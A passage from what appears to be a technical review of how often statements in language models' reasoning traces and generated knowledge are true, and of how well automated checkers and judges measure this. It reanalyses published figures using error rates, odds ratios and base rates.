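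ReasonDiag similarly flags a step as a factual error if the sources are missing or conflict, because its designers preferred false alarms to missed errors. In their test, which combined factual and logical errors, it caught 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught 66% of the wrong steps, and 43% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Either checker would put many sound traces in the hallucinated group.

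Counting statements as false when no evidence is found can make truth appear linked to correct answers. Suppose 80% of a model's statements are true on every topic. A checker rejects every false statement, but it finds support for 95% of the true ones on well-known topics and only 70% on obscure topics. The model answers 70% of the well-known questions correctly and 30% of the obscure ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, 70% of the statements behind right answers would appear true, compared with 62% of those behind wrong answers, although 80% are true in both groups.

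Letting the verifier abstain avoids forced guesses but changes which traces remain in the sample. Gekhman and colleagues discarded traces with no facts and traces with any fact the verifier couldn't settle. Longer traces are more likely to contain an unsettled fact. If the verifier abstains on 3% of facts, independently, 86% of traces with five facts survive but only 54% of those with twenty. The remaining sample over-represents short traces and well-documented subjects. Vague statements also drop out, and a model may well produce more of them where its knowledge is weakest.

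There is little evidence for the verifier's accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues estimate it at about 100% after checking only 20 labels, ten "correct" and ten "incorrect", and finding all of them right. If 5% of the "incorrect" labels were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no mistakes 60% of the time. Finding no errors in 20 checks is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of up to 14%. For either label alone, with ten checks, the limit is 26%. Showing that the error rate is below 2% would have taken about 150 checks without a mistake. The 20 facts also exclude the abstentions, which are presumably the hardest cases.

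### Claim-by-claim checkers in 2026

Many current checkers are based on FActScore (2023), which splits a biography into single facts and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. SAFE (2024) extended the method to other subjects. It rewrites vague references, removes irrelevant facts and searches the web for evidence on the rest. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each claim.

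Newer versions are mostly designed to save time and money. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two of them. VeriFastScore trains one small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly a single pass, and FaStFact skips some searches when the model is confident. *EAVer* (2026) also sends confident cases straight to a verdict, and it groups related claims so they can share evidence. Skipping the search is risky for generated statements because the checker relies on its own memory, which may contain the same errors as the generator's.

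In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured VeriScore's error by having two of the researchers label the same 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on only 78%. Where both researchers agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

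The sample was balanced between accepted and rejected claims, so these figures give a rough error rate for each kind of claim. Of every 200 claims, 132 had support, and VeriScore accepted 97 of them (73%). The other 68 lacked support, and it rejected 65 (96%). It was therefore much more likely to reject a supported claim than to accept an unsupported one. If those rates held elsewhere, its false support rate (*EAVer*'s term for the share of unsupported claims that a checker accepts) would be about 4%. If it then reported that 60% of claims had support, the real share would be about 80%.

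The choice of evidence matters even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that answered at length. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that the search results had supported. Claim extraction is also unstable, with two runs on the same responses producing identical lists of claims less than half the time.

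VeriScore also gives full credit to statements that are true but irrelevant. Removing these with a relevance filter lowered the scores by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests, again for models that wrote long answers. Human judges agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals, so these drops are upper limits.

Some claims can't be settled even with good evidence. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada et al., 2026) uses claims from model answers to questions about misinformation on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim from about nine preselected web pages. Of the 1,738 claims in the final test, 929 were supported, 250 were false, and 559, almost a third, could not be settled from the evidence.

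Niwa and colleagues then tested language models as checkers and scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three labels equally. Without evidence, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. With the passage the annotators had relied on, the scores rose to 0.77 and 0.75. When the models had to find that passage among up to ten pages, both scored about 0.70. Even current checkers need evidence, and they still make many mistakes with it.

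All six models in the test were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking side remarks. Given the full source page, Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct claims and 77% of the side remarks. For GPT-5.1 the gap was smaller, 71% against 75%, and could be due to chance. Lower accuracy on direct claims makes it harder to study the link between truth and correct answers, because those claims are the most likely to affect the answer.

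### Judges that see the reasoning

A model judging an answer can also be shown the reasoning chain behind it, which contains more information than the answer alone. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how this affects the judgment, using 500 questions from each of several benchmarks. One model wrote a reasoning chain and a short answer. A judge then saw the question and answer, either with or without the chain. It replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without writing any reasoning of its own. The pass rate is the share of answers the judge marked "certain".

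In one setting on Natural Questions, Qwen3-32B answered 35.6% of the questions correctly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B judged its answers. With the chain, the judge accepted 93.6% of the answers, up from 63.8%, but the share of its verdicts that were correct fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The table separates right from wrong answers for this judge and two stronger ones. The acceptance rates are calculated from the published figures, and each cell gives the result without the chain and then with it.

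| Judge | Author of the answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 76% → 99% | 57% → 91% | 54.6% → 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 90.0% → 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94% → 97% | 17% → 87% | 88.0% → 51.6% |

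The chains affected strong judges too. With Qwen3-8B's chains, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more wrong answers, but also many more right ones, than it did without them. Its agreement still rose because more than three-quarters of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong. With DeepSeek-V3.1's chains, both strong judges accepted most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that these chains look plausible even when they lead to a wrong answer.

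A high share of correct answers can also hide the problem, because a judge that accepts nearly every answer will then usually be right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the Qwen3-8B judge saw the chains, its agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, mostly because it accepted 99% of the answers.

Tu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of truth from that of fluency. They put true but irrelevant statements, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the chains. This lowered the Qwen3-8B judge's pass rate from 91.0% to 61.0%. Making the inserted statements false lowered it further, to 47.6%. Adding irrelevant statements therefore had a larger effect than making them false.

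These judges had no access to evidence, and newer models may be harder to sway. Niwa and colleagues tested for a similar effect in checkers that were given evidence. They added the question and the full response around each claim, and told the checkers to use this material only to work out what the claim referred to. One open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled 54% of claims as supported without the surrounding text and 93% with it, although it had the deciding passage both times. GPT-5.1's score fell only from 0.78 to 0.71, and Sonnet 5's from 0.76 to 0.75.

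It is safer to check each fact without the trace, as Gekhman and colleagues did. The extractor then has to write any missing context into the fact. For example, it would change "The player with the lowest score wins" to "In golf, the player with the lowest score wins" before the fact reaches the checker.

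## How often generated statements are true

Published shares of true statements range from about 43%, for the GPT-2-era models that wrote self-talk's clarifications, to about 99%, for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), as reported by the news site Aigazine.

| Source | Generator | Material checked | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz and colleagues | Eight models of the GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet families | Up to 50 rectifying clarifications per model and task | Three crowd workers | About 43% true in the breakdown, about 60% in the discussion |
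| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3 | Up to 100 selected statements that changed the prediction | Two experts | 83% true |
| Cao and Jiang | GPT-3 | 200 statements on 40 picture questions | Two annotators | 94.5% true |
| Chen and colleagues | FLAN-T5 | Texts for 500 Google queries | Entailment model with retrieved evidence | 58.40% supported |
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA | Same queries | Same | 94.20% supported |
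| Chen and colleagues | ChatGPT | Same queries | Same | 83.63% supported |
| Chen and colleagues | None (retrieved passages) | Same queries | Same | 97.78% supported |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claims in answers to ChatGPT-style prompts | AI grader with web access | 99.2% not marked false |

This table can't be read as a trend, because the rows differ in almost everything besides the generator. GPT-3 appears in two rows that are 11.5 points apart, one with questions about everyday numbers and school science and the other with questions about pictures.

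The last column also mixes two standards. Chen and colleagues' checker counted a statement as correct only if it found supporting evidence, while the GPT-5.2 figure includes every claim that the grader didn't mark as incorrect. Chen and colleagues also reported that the evidence contradicted 13.80% of FLAN-T5's statements, 2.77% of ChatGPT's and 1.00% of LLaMA's. By OpenAI's standard, LLaMA would score 99.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.2, which was released more than two years later. These scores don't show that the two models are equally truthful, because LLaMA was writing encyclopedia-style background for questions that Wikipedia answers, while GPT-5.2 was responding to whatever people ask a chatbot.

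### Inside the early figures

Shwartz and colleagues give two figures for what appears to be the same sample. In their discussion, they report that about 60% of the clarifications that led to a correct prediction are factually correct. In their breakdown by model and task, the mean across all eight generators is only 42.7%. Averaged over the tasks without weighting for sample size, the share is 36% for the larger XLNet model, 37% for a compressed version of GPT-2, and 50% for each of the two largest GPT-2 models.

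The breakdown also covers two other knowledge sources. COMeT, a model trained on a collection of everyday situations, averages 61%, and ConceptNet, a database of common knowledge, averages 46%. Including them raises the overall mean only to 45%.

The paper does not explain the difference. Helpfulness has a similar gap, at 40% in the text and an average of 28% in the breakdown. Both gaps would nearly close if about a quarter of the sampled clarifications were incomprehensible and the breakdown counted these as failures while the text excluded them. This is only a guess, because the paper says both sets of figures cover understandable clarifications. On either figure for truth, the crowd workers rejected at least two in five statements.

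Most of the errors behind Cao and Jiang's 94.5% came from two or three questions on which the generator was wrong every time. Cao and Jiang also scored each question by the best of its five statements, so a question fails only if a judge considers all five false. The score was 96.3%, which matches three failures among the 80 combinations of judge and question. Such failures would almost never happen if false statements were scattered at random. Those three cases would account for 15 of the roughly 22 "false" labels in the sample. Generating more statements doesn't help much with such questions.

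The retrieved passages in Chen and colleagues' study can be used to test the checker. Both the passages and most of the checker's evidence came from Wikipedia, so the passages should score close to 100%. They did on the Google queries, but on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations about topics with Wikipedia pages, the checker marked only 91.96% of the retrieved text as supported and 2.87% as contradicted. LLaMA scored 89.46% there and ChatGPT 88.51%, both within four points of the retrieved text. Some of the apparent errors in the generated text are therefore probably mistakes by the checker.

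The model labelled ChatGPT in this study is text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that accepts written instructions. FLAN-T5, the weakest of the three, had extra training in following instructions, on about 1,800 language tasks, while LLaMA was a base model without it. This training evidently didn't make FLAN-T5 a reliable source of facts, although FLAN-T5 was also much smaller than LLaMA (11 billion parameters against 65 billion). Chen and colleagues tried several prompts for each dataset and reported results from the best one, so a user with an untested prompt might get less factual text.

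### What raises and lowers the rate

Models are less reliable on subjects that few people look up. Chen and colleagues sorted the Wizard of Wikipedia topics by how often people viewed the matching Wikipedia page between 2015 and 2021, and found that LLaMA's text was less factual on the rarely viewed ones. The *LLMPEDIA* audit suggests the same, although evidence is scarcer on obscure subjects, which affects both results. Page views are also only a proxy for how often a fact appears in the training text, which is what should matter.

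How often the statements are true also depends on the kind of question. In Shwartz and colleagues' breakdown, the eight generators average 58% true statements on the general questions of CommonsenseQA and 34% on the physical questions of PIQA, a wider gap than the one between the best and worst generators. Of the other two sources, ConceptNet did best on CommonsenseQA (86%), whose questions come from ConceptNet, and COMeT did best on the social benchmark built from its own training data (76%).

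Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA texts of more than 40 tokens had higher error rates when they had more sentences, and they recommend asking for concise background. Some of the increase may come from the minimum rule, under which longer texts fail more often even if each sentence is just as reliable. A study would have to compare the accuracy of early and late sentences to show that models become less accurate as they go on.

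In Chen and colleagues' tests, good demonstrations usually made the output less factual. Length may also explain this surprising result.

| Questions | Generator | Supported without demonstrations | Supported with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries | FLAN-T5 | 58.40% | 20.75% |
| Google queries | LLaMA | 94.20% | 89.00% |
| Google queries | ChatGPT | 83.63% | 86.07% |
| Conversations | FLAN-T5 | 77.90% | 76.50% |
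| Conversations | LLaMA | 89.46% | 85.07% |
| Conversations | ChatGPT | 88.51% | 85.75% |

The sharp drop in FLAN-T5's supported share in the first row may be unreliable. With demonstrations, its supported, unverified and contradicted shares add up to 108.55%, so at least one of them must be wrong. Demonstrations lowered the supported share in four of the other five rows, by between 1.4 and 5.2 points, and raised it in the remaining one.

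Chen and colleagues think this happened because the models imitated the fairly long passages in the demonstrations, and longer output gave them more chances to make mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't hold length fixed while changing the demonstrations. They showed that the choice of examples matters. When they picked the eight of 30 random candidates with the best combined score for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness, ChatGPT's supported share on the conversations rose from 85.8% to 87.7%, still slightly below its result with no demonstrations.

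The evidence on whether larger models generate true statements more often is mixed. Among the GPT-2 models in self-talk, the average share of true clarifications rises with size, from 37% for the compressed version to 50% for the two largest. For XLNet, the average falls from 40% for the smaller version to 32% for the larger one on the four tasks with figures for both. Chen and colleagues found that FLAN-T5's score on the Google queries also fell, from 65.7% with 3 billion parameters to 58.4% with 11 billion, but LLaMA's rose from 65.6% with 33 billion to 94.2% with 65 billion.

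Liu and colleagues also varied the size of GPT-3, but measured the gain in answer accuracy on NumerSense rather than the truth of the statements. Statements from the 175-billion-parameter version raised T5's accuracy by 10.5 points and those from the 6.7-billion version by 5.0, while those from two smaller versions made no significant difference. They conclude that a generator has to be fairly large to write "useful and reliable" knowledge. Their experiment supports "useful" but doesn't establish "reliable", because accuracy could have risen if the larger models' statements were truer, more relevant, or both.

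The way a program picks each next token also affects how often its statements are true. Shwartz and colleagues restricted their generators to the most probable tokens because, in early tests, this kept the text closer to the models' training data, though it also made the text blander. A generator can thus produce true statements more often by writing safe generalities, some of which will not help answer the question.

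### Three measures for current models

Developers now publish many figures on factuality or hallucination, which measure one of three things: the share of questions a model answers correctly, the share of answers that contain an error, or the share of individual statements that are true. A model can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that models answer from memory, belongs to the first group. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.9% right in Gekhman and colleagues' tests. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, got 70.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page presenting results from Anthropic's own report on the model. Recall of obscure facts has improved a great deal.

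The remaining 29.8% includes questions that the model declined to answer, so it isn't an error rate. Another test on the same page, 100Q-Hard, separates wrong answers from uncertain responses. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. When it gave an answer, it was right 69% of the time. Wrong answers were about twice as common as uncertain responses.

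AA-Omniscience, a benchmark covering 42 fields, ranks models on how well they recall facts and how well they avoid wrong answers when they don't know. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Fable 5 came first on recall but only 15th on avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off between two versions of Claude Mythos. On factual questions without documents to consult, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers, which would look like progress if nothing else were measured, but it also gave more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

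None of these scores can be used to estimate how often generated background knowledge is true. Each benchmark question requires one particular fact, often an obscure one. Background statements are less constrained, so a model can generate facts it is able to state correctly and leave out others. Similarly, someone who can't name the tenth king of Nepal may still be able to say several true things about Nepal. The share of true statements could therefore be much higher than the share of correct answers, and the older figures in the first table suggest that it often is.

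The figures for GPT-5.2 and its predecessors cover the other two groups. OpenAI used prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and Aigazine reported the following rates.

| Model | Claims that were false | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The error rate per answer is six to seven times the rate per claim because an answer contains several claims. The comparison is rough, since the last column counts only major errors. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of claims that were false fell by 47%, while the share of answers with a major error fell by 34%. Newer models aren't always more truthful, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

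The error rates for political claims in Wilde and colleagues' study were roughly similar, but those models could search the web. A model without search would probably do worse, particularly on recent events.

OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its newer GPT-6 Astra, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the announcement to show that the rates changed to 2% and 9.4% a few hours after it first appeared, then returned to the original values within two days. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also pointed out that the model's technical report doesn't give the number of test items.

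For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested models on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measured how often a model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user flagged. OpenAI warns that such conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates should be much higher than in normal use.

A test built from old mistakes can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each make errors in 5% of all conversations, but in different ones. If the test includes only conversations where the first model went wrong, that model will look much worse than the second, although the two are equally reliable overall. The same bias could affect the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol if many of the flagged errors came from Sol or closely related models. Astra may well be much more truthful than Sol,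 but a random sample of conversations would measure the difference better.

### Does reasoning make the output more truthful?

Reasoning raises the share of questions a model answers correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues turned on reasoning for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its accuracy rose from 20.6% to 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 56.9% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and works. Ma and Hewitt also reported a 15-point gain on TriviaQA.

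These are averages, and on some questions writing a trace makes the answer worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly without a trace but wrongly after writing one. An average gain of 7 points could mean that reasoning corrected 7 answers in 100 and made none wrong, or that it corrected 20 and made 13 wrong. In the second case, a system that skipped the trace on those 13 questions would be much more accurate than one that always wrote it.

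Reasoning's effect on the share of answers that contain an error depends partly on how often the model declines to answer. If it always answers, each extra right answer to a short question means one fewer wrong answer. But if reasoning also leads it to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, right and wrong answers can both increase. Both increased between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic doesn't attribute that change to reasoning.

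OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over Sol on the flagged conversations was especially large at very low reasoning settings. This could be because Sol made many more errors when it reasoned briefly and longer reasoning removed some of them, or because Astra's training specifically improved its quick answers. Comparing the two models therefore can't show how reasoning affects either one.

The share of true statements is the hardest of the three to determine, because a model with reasoning switched off writes no trace to use as a comparison. A researcher could compare the statements in the final answers with reasoning on and off, or the facts in short and long traces on the same questions. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in their traces, but their main results don't include the overall share that was true.

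Several studies cited in the mixed-mode paper report that long traces can introduce unsupported claims or build on early mistakes. These findings don't necessarily mean that a smaller share of the statements in long traces is true, because a longer trace would contain more false statements even at the same truth rate.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports, examined whether methods that make models better at reasoning also make them less reliable about facts. None of the 58 sources it reviewed on this question established, under matched conditions, that a specific change had both effects. The trade-off may still exist. A newer reasoning model that hallucinates more than its predecessor usually also differs from it in training data, answer length and tendency to guess, and any of these could be responsible.

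## Comparing the statements behind right and wrong answers

In their self-talk paper, Shwartz and colleagues had human judges assess the clarifications that the answering model relied on. The judges found about 60% factually correct when the model's prediction was right and 12% when it was wrong. These two figures probably measure different things, so the large gap between them may not reflect a link between truth and correct answers.

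### Where the 12% comes from

The 60% comes from the crowd workers' ratings. The researchers sorted the harmful clarifications into error types themselves, and the paper describes no crowd ratings for them. The paper's text gives a percentage for only one type. The researchers labeled 12.4% of the harmful clarifications "correct", meaning that they supported an alternative acceptable answer.

The 12% is therefore very likely the 12.4%, rounded, though Shwartz and colleagues don't state where the 12% comes from. If so, it isn't a truth rate.

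Many true statements would then be missing from the 12%. For example, one harmful clarification said that being autistic means having problems with social interaction and communication. That is a fair description, but the researchers labeled it "relevant", the type for sound knowledge that wasn't enough to settle the question. The harmful sample also included nonsensical text, which lowered the share of every other type, whereas the crowd workers' figure excludes such text.

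The real share of true statements among the harmful clarifications is unknown but probably well above 12%. The 60% figure is also doubtful, since the breakdown by model averages only about 43%. True statements may still have been much more common behind Self-talk's right answers than behind its wrong ones, but the published figures can't establish this.

### Statements that corrected an answer and statements that spoiled it

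Liu and colleagues' two expert judges found 93% of the rectifying statements helpful. They found 21% of the misleading statements helpful and 39% harmful, leaving 40% neutral. So in many cases T5 dropped a right answer after reading a statement that the experts didn't consider harmful.

Of the statements that were both rectifying and helpful, 95% were factual, while 86% of those that were both misleading and harmful were not factual. The second figure covers only the 39% of misleading statements that the experts found harmful. False statements, such as the claim that a game of chess has two outcomes, were also more likely to be labelled harmful. The two figures therefore can't be used to compare how often the statements behind corrected and spoiled answers were true.

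The published percentages do allow a rough estimate of the real truth rates. Overall, the experts found 72% of the statements helpful. If $x$ is the share of rectifying statements in the sample, then

$$0.93x + 0.21(1 - x) = 0.72$$

which gives $x \approx 0.71$. A sample of 100 would contain about 71 rectifying and 29 misleading statements, divided as follows.

| Group | Statements | False |
|---|---|---|
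| Rectifying and helpful | 66 | 3 |
| Rectifying, not helpful | 5 | Unknown |
| Misleading and harmful | 11 | 10 |
| Misleading, not harmful | 18 | Unknown |
| All | 100 | 17 |

The total of 17 follows from the overall truth rate of 83%. The known groups account for 13 false statements, so the other four must be in the two unknown rows. Between 3 and 7 of the rectifying statements were therefore false, and between 10 and 14 of the misleading ones. In other words, about 90% to 96% of the rectifying statements were true, and so were about 52% to 66% of the misleading ones. (This assumes that the percentages pool the whole sample, and rounding could shift the results by a few points.)

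That is still a clear difference of roughly 25 to 45 points, but it is much smaller than the 81 points the subset figures suggest. The 86% is also based on only about 11 statements. Liu and colleagues conclude that improving factuality is a promising way to make generated knowledge more helpful. It may well be, but at least half of the misleading statements were probably already true.

### From the share of true statements to the chance of a right answer

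To calculate the chance of a right answer from the shares of true statements behind right and wrong answers, we also need the model's accuracy. In an invented example, 90% of the statements behind right answers are true, compared with 60% of those behind wrong answers, and the model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right.

| | True statement | False statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 630 | 70 | 700 |
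| Wrong answer | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

The rows give the original percentages, with true statements behind 630 of the 700 right answers (90%) and 180 of the 300 wrong ones (60%). The columns give the chance of a right answer, which is 630 out of 810 (78%) after a true statement and 70 out of 190 (37%) after a false one.

If the model took a harder test and got only 200 questions right, with the 90% and 60% unchanged, true statements would precede 180 right answers and 480 wrong ones. The chance of a right answer after a true statement would fall to 27%, compared with 6% after a false one. A true statement would still make a right answer more likely, but the answer following it would probably be wrong.

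In general, with $a$ for the accuracy, $t_R$ for the share of true statements behind right answers and $t_W$ for the share behind wrong answers,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{true}) = \frac{a\,t_R}{a\,t_R + (1 - a)\,t_W}$$

One measure is the same on both tests. The odds ratio multiplies the two cells where truth and success agree and divides by the product of the other two:

$$\frac{630 \times 120}{70 \times 180} = 6$$

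The harder test also gives an odds ratio of 6 (180 × 320 divided by 20 × 480), so the odds of a right answer are six times as high after a true statement as after a false one. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no link. Because the odds ratio doesn't depend on how many right and wrong answers a study includes, it is useful for comparing studies that chose their own mix. But it is unstable when one of the cells is nearly empty. In Liu and colleagues' sample, for example, the type of four false statements is unknown, so the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to about 21.

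### Explanations checked against a passage

A third comparison comes from *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022). Ye and Durrett gave models a short text and a question about it, and had them write both an answer and an explanation. They counted an explanation as factual if the text supported it, so the study measures how accurately a model reads, not how accurately it recalls facts about the world.

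One question set, AdvHotpot, uses encyclopedia paragraphs mixed with versions doctored to mislead. The other is synthetic. Its texts consist of sentences such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and the model has to combine two of them to work out who hangs out with a student. Each set has 250 questions. A program checked the synthetic explanations against the text, and the researchers judged the AdvHotpot explanations by hand. Their agreement on factuality had a kappa of 0.85 on the 100 they both labelled.

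Ye and Durrett report how often factuality and correctness matched, meaning that the explanation was factual and the answer right, or neither. When the model wrote its explanation before its answer, the two matched 80.0% of the time for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on AdvHotpot, and 45.6% of the time for OPT, an open model from Meta, on the synthetic questions. A coin flip would match half the time, so OPT's figure seems to suggest that the factuality of its explanations did not help predict whether its answers were right.

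The match rate is misleading here. The match rate, the published accuracy and the share of factual explanations are enough to reconstruct the full counts.

| | InstructGPT, AdvHotpot | OPT, synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, factual explanation | 152 | 66 |
| Right answer, non-factual explanation | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong answer, factual explanation | 47 | 127 |
| Wrong answer, non-factual explanation | 48 | 48 |
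| Chance of a right answer after a factual explanation | 76% | 34% |
| Chance of a right answer after a non-factual one | 6% | 16% |

OPT was twice as likely to be right after a factual explanation as after a non-factual one. Its match rate is low because it wrote 193 factual explanations but gave only 75 right answers. At least 118 factual explanations therefore came with wrong answers, so its match rate could be at most 53%. If factuality and correctness had been unrelated, the rate would have been about 39%.

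The link was still much weaker for OPT than for InstructGPT on AdvHotpot, and results from the other models explain why. In the next table, all four models answered the same synthetic questions, writing an explanation before each answer. An explanation is consistent if it leads to the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

| Model | Consistent explanations | Factual behind right answers | Factual behind wrong answers | Odds ratio |
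|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47.2% | 88% | 73% | 2.8 |
| InstructGPT | 64.8% | 84% | 58% | 3.7 |
| GPT-3 | 64.8% | 78% | 43% | 4.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.2% | 98% | 51% | 50 |

In these puzzles, if the model's answer follows from two true sentences, the answer is right. A factual explanation can therefore accompany a wrong answer only if the answer doesn't follow from it. OPT often copied two true sentences and then gave a name that they didn't support. The truth of an explanation predicts a correct answer well only when the model's answer follows from that explanation.

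Ye and Durrett also had models answer first and explain afterwards. For InstructGPT on the synthetic questions, the link between factual explanations and right answers was far stronger in this order. The explanation was factual for 88% of the right answers and only 8% of the wrong ones, an odds ratio of about 82. These explanations can't have influenced the answers, because the model wrote the answers first. One question asks who calls a governor. The model wrongly answers "Tiffany", and can justify that name only by getting a fact wrong. It claims that Nicholas, whom Tiffany does call, is a governor, but in the text he is a musician.

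The odds ratio of 82 is probably the study's most important result for anyone reading a right-versus-wrong comparison, because it arose even though the explanation had no effect on the answer. A strong link between true explanations and correct answers is therefore very weak evidence that the truth of the explanations caused the correct answers.

The 76% and 6% for AdvHotpot also shouldn't be applied to ordinary questions, because the researchers built that set from 125 questions the model had answered correctly without explanations and 125 it had got wrong. The odds ratio, about 52, should carry over better to a different mix of questions. But one of the four counts used to calculate it is only three, and raising that count to six would cut the ratio to about 25.

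### Thirteen models on exam questions

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared right and wrong answers on a much larger scale, using MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from school mathematics to professional law. The models had no text to consult, so the facts in their reasoning came from memory.

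The researchers gave four strong models each question and its correct answer and asked them to list the knowledge needed to solve it. A program grouped similar facts and kept one from each group, leaving about eight reference facts per question. A small model, trained to copy GPT-4o's judgments, then labelled whether each answer's reasoning applied each reference fact correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Knowledge precision is the share of applied facts that the reasoning applied correctly.

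| Model | Questions answered correctly | Precision behind right answers | Precision behind wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.6% | 98.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.1% | 99.5% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.0% | 98.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88.4% | 99.3% | 88.2% |

In all thirteen models, the statements behind right answers had higher precision than those behind wrong answers. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for the largest model to 37 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For right answers, precision stayed between 98.1% and 99.5%.

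The formula from the invented example turns these shares into chances. If we pick one of Llama-3-8B's answers at random, and then one of the reference facts it applied in that answer, the answer has a 69% chance of being right when the model applied the fact correctly. That is barely above its overall accuracy of 64.6%. When the model applied the fact incorrectly, the chance is only 12%. Finding an error is much more informative than finding a correct fact, because errors are rare and correct facts are common behind both right and wrong answers.

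Precision only approximates a truth rate. The judge checks a fixed list of facts, so a trace could contain several false claims unrelated to that list and still score 100%. The score also drops when the model misuses a true fact. The reference facts are mostly accurate. GPT-4o with web search accepted 94.1% of about 4,000, and the researchers checked 100 of the rejected ones by hand and found only 33 to be false.

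For the DeepSeek models, Hwang and colleagues judged only the shorter explanation written after the reasoning trace, because the traces were long and repetitive. The model has usually settled on an answer by then, so the comparison for these models may resemble Ye and Durrett's answer-first condition, where a wrong answer necessarily came with a false explanation.

### Averages across models

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) reports the strongest link of all, a correlation of 0.998 between accuracy and the truth of the knowledge in medical reasoning. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rise together along a straight line.

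The researchers had GPT-4o split each trace into steps and turn the medical knowledge in each step into a query. GPT-4o then retrieved an answer from medical textbooks and judged whether the step agreed with that answer. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree. The researchers tested several versions of two 7-billion-parameter models on five medical benchmarks.

The study doesn't compare the traces behind right and wrong answers. Its correlations appear to be calculated across a handful of model versions, using one average per version. Recalculating from the averages for the four versions in its main results gives a correlation of about 0.99, so the reported 0.998 presumably comes from a similarly small set.

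Such a correlation across models can be perfect even if, within each model, the truth of the facts is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Suppose one model gets 50% of its facts and 40% of its answers right, and another gets 70% of its facts and 60% of its answers right. The correlation across these two models is perfect, but each model's facts could be just as accurate when its answer is wrong as when it is right. A model that has learned more medicine will probably get more facts and more answers right, whether or not accurate facts in a trace predict a correct answer.

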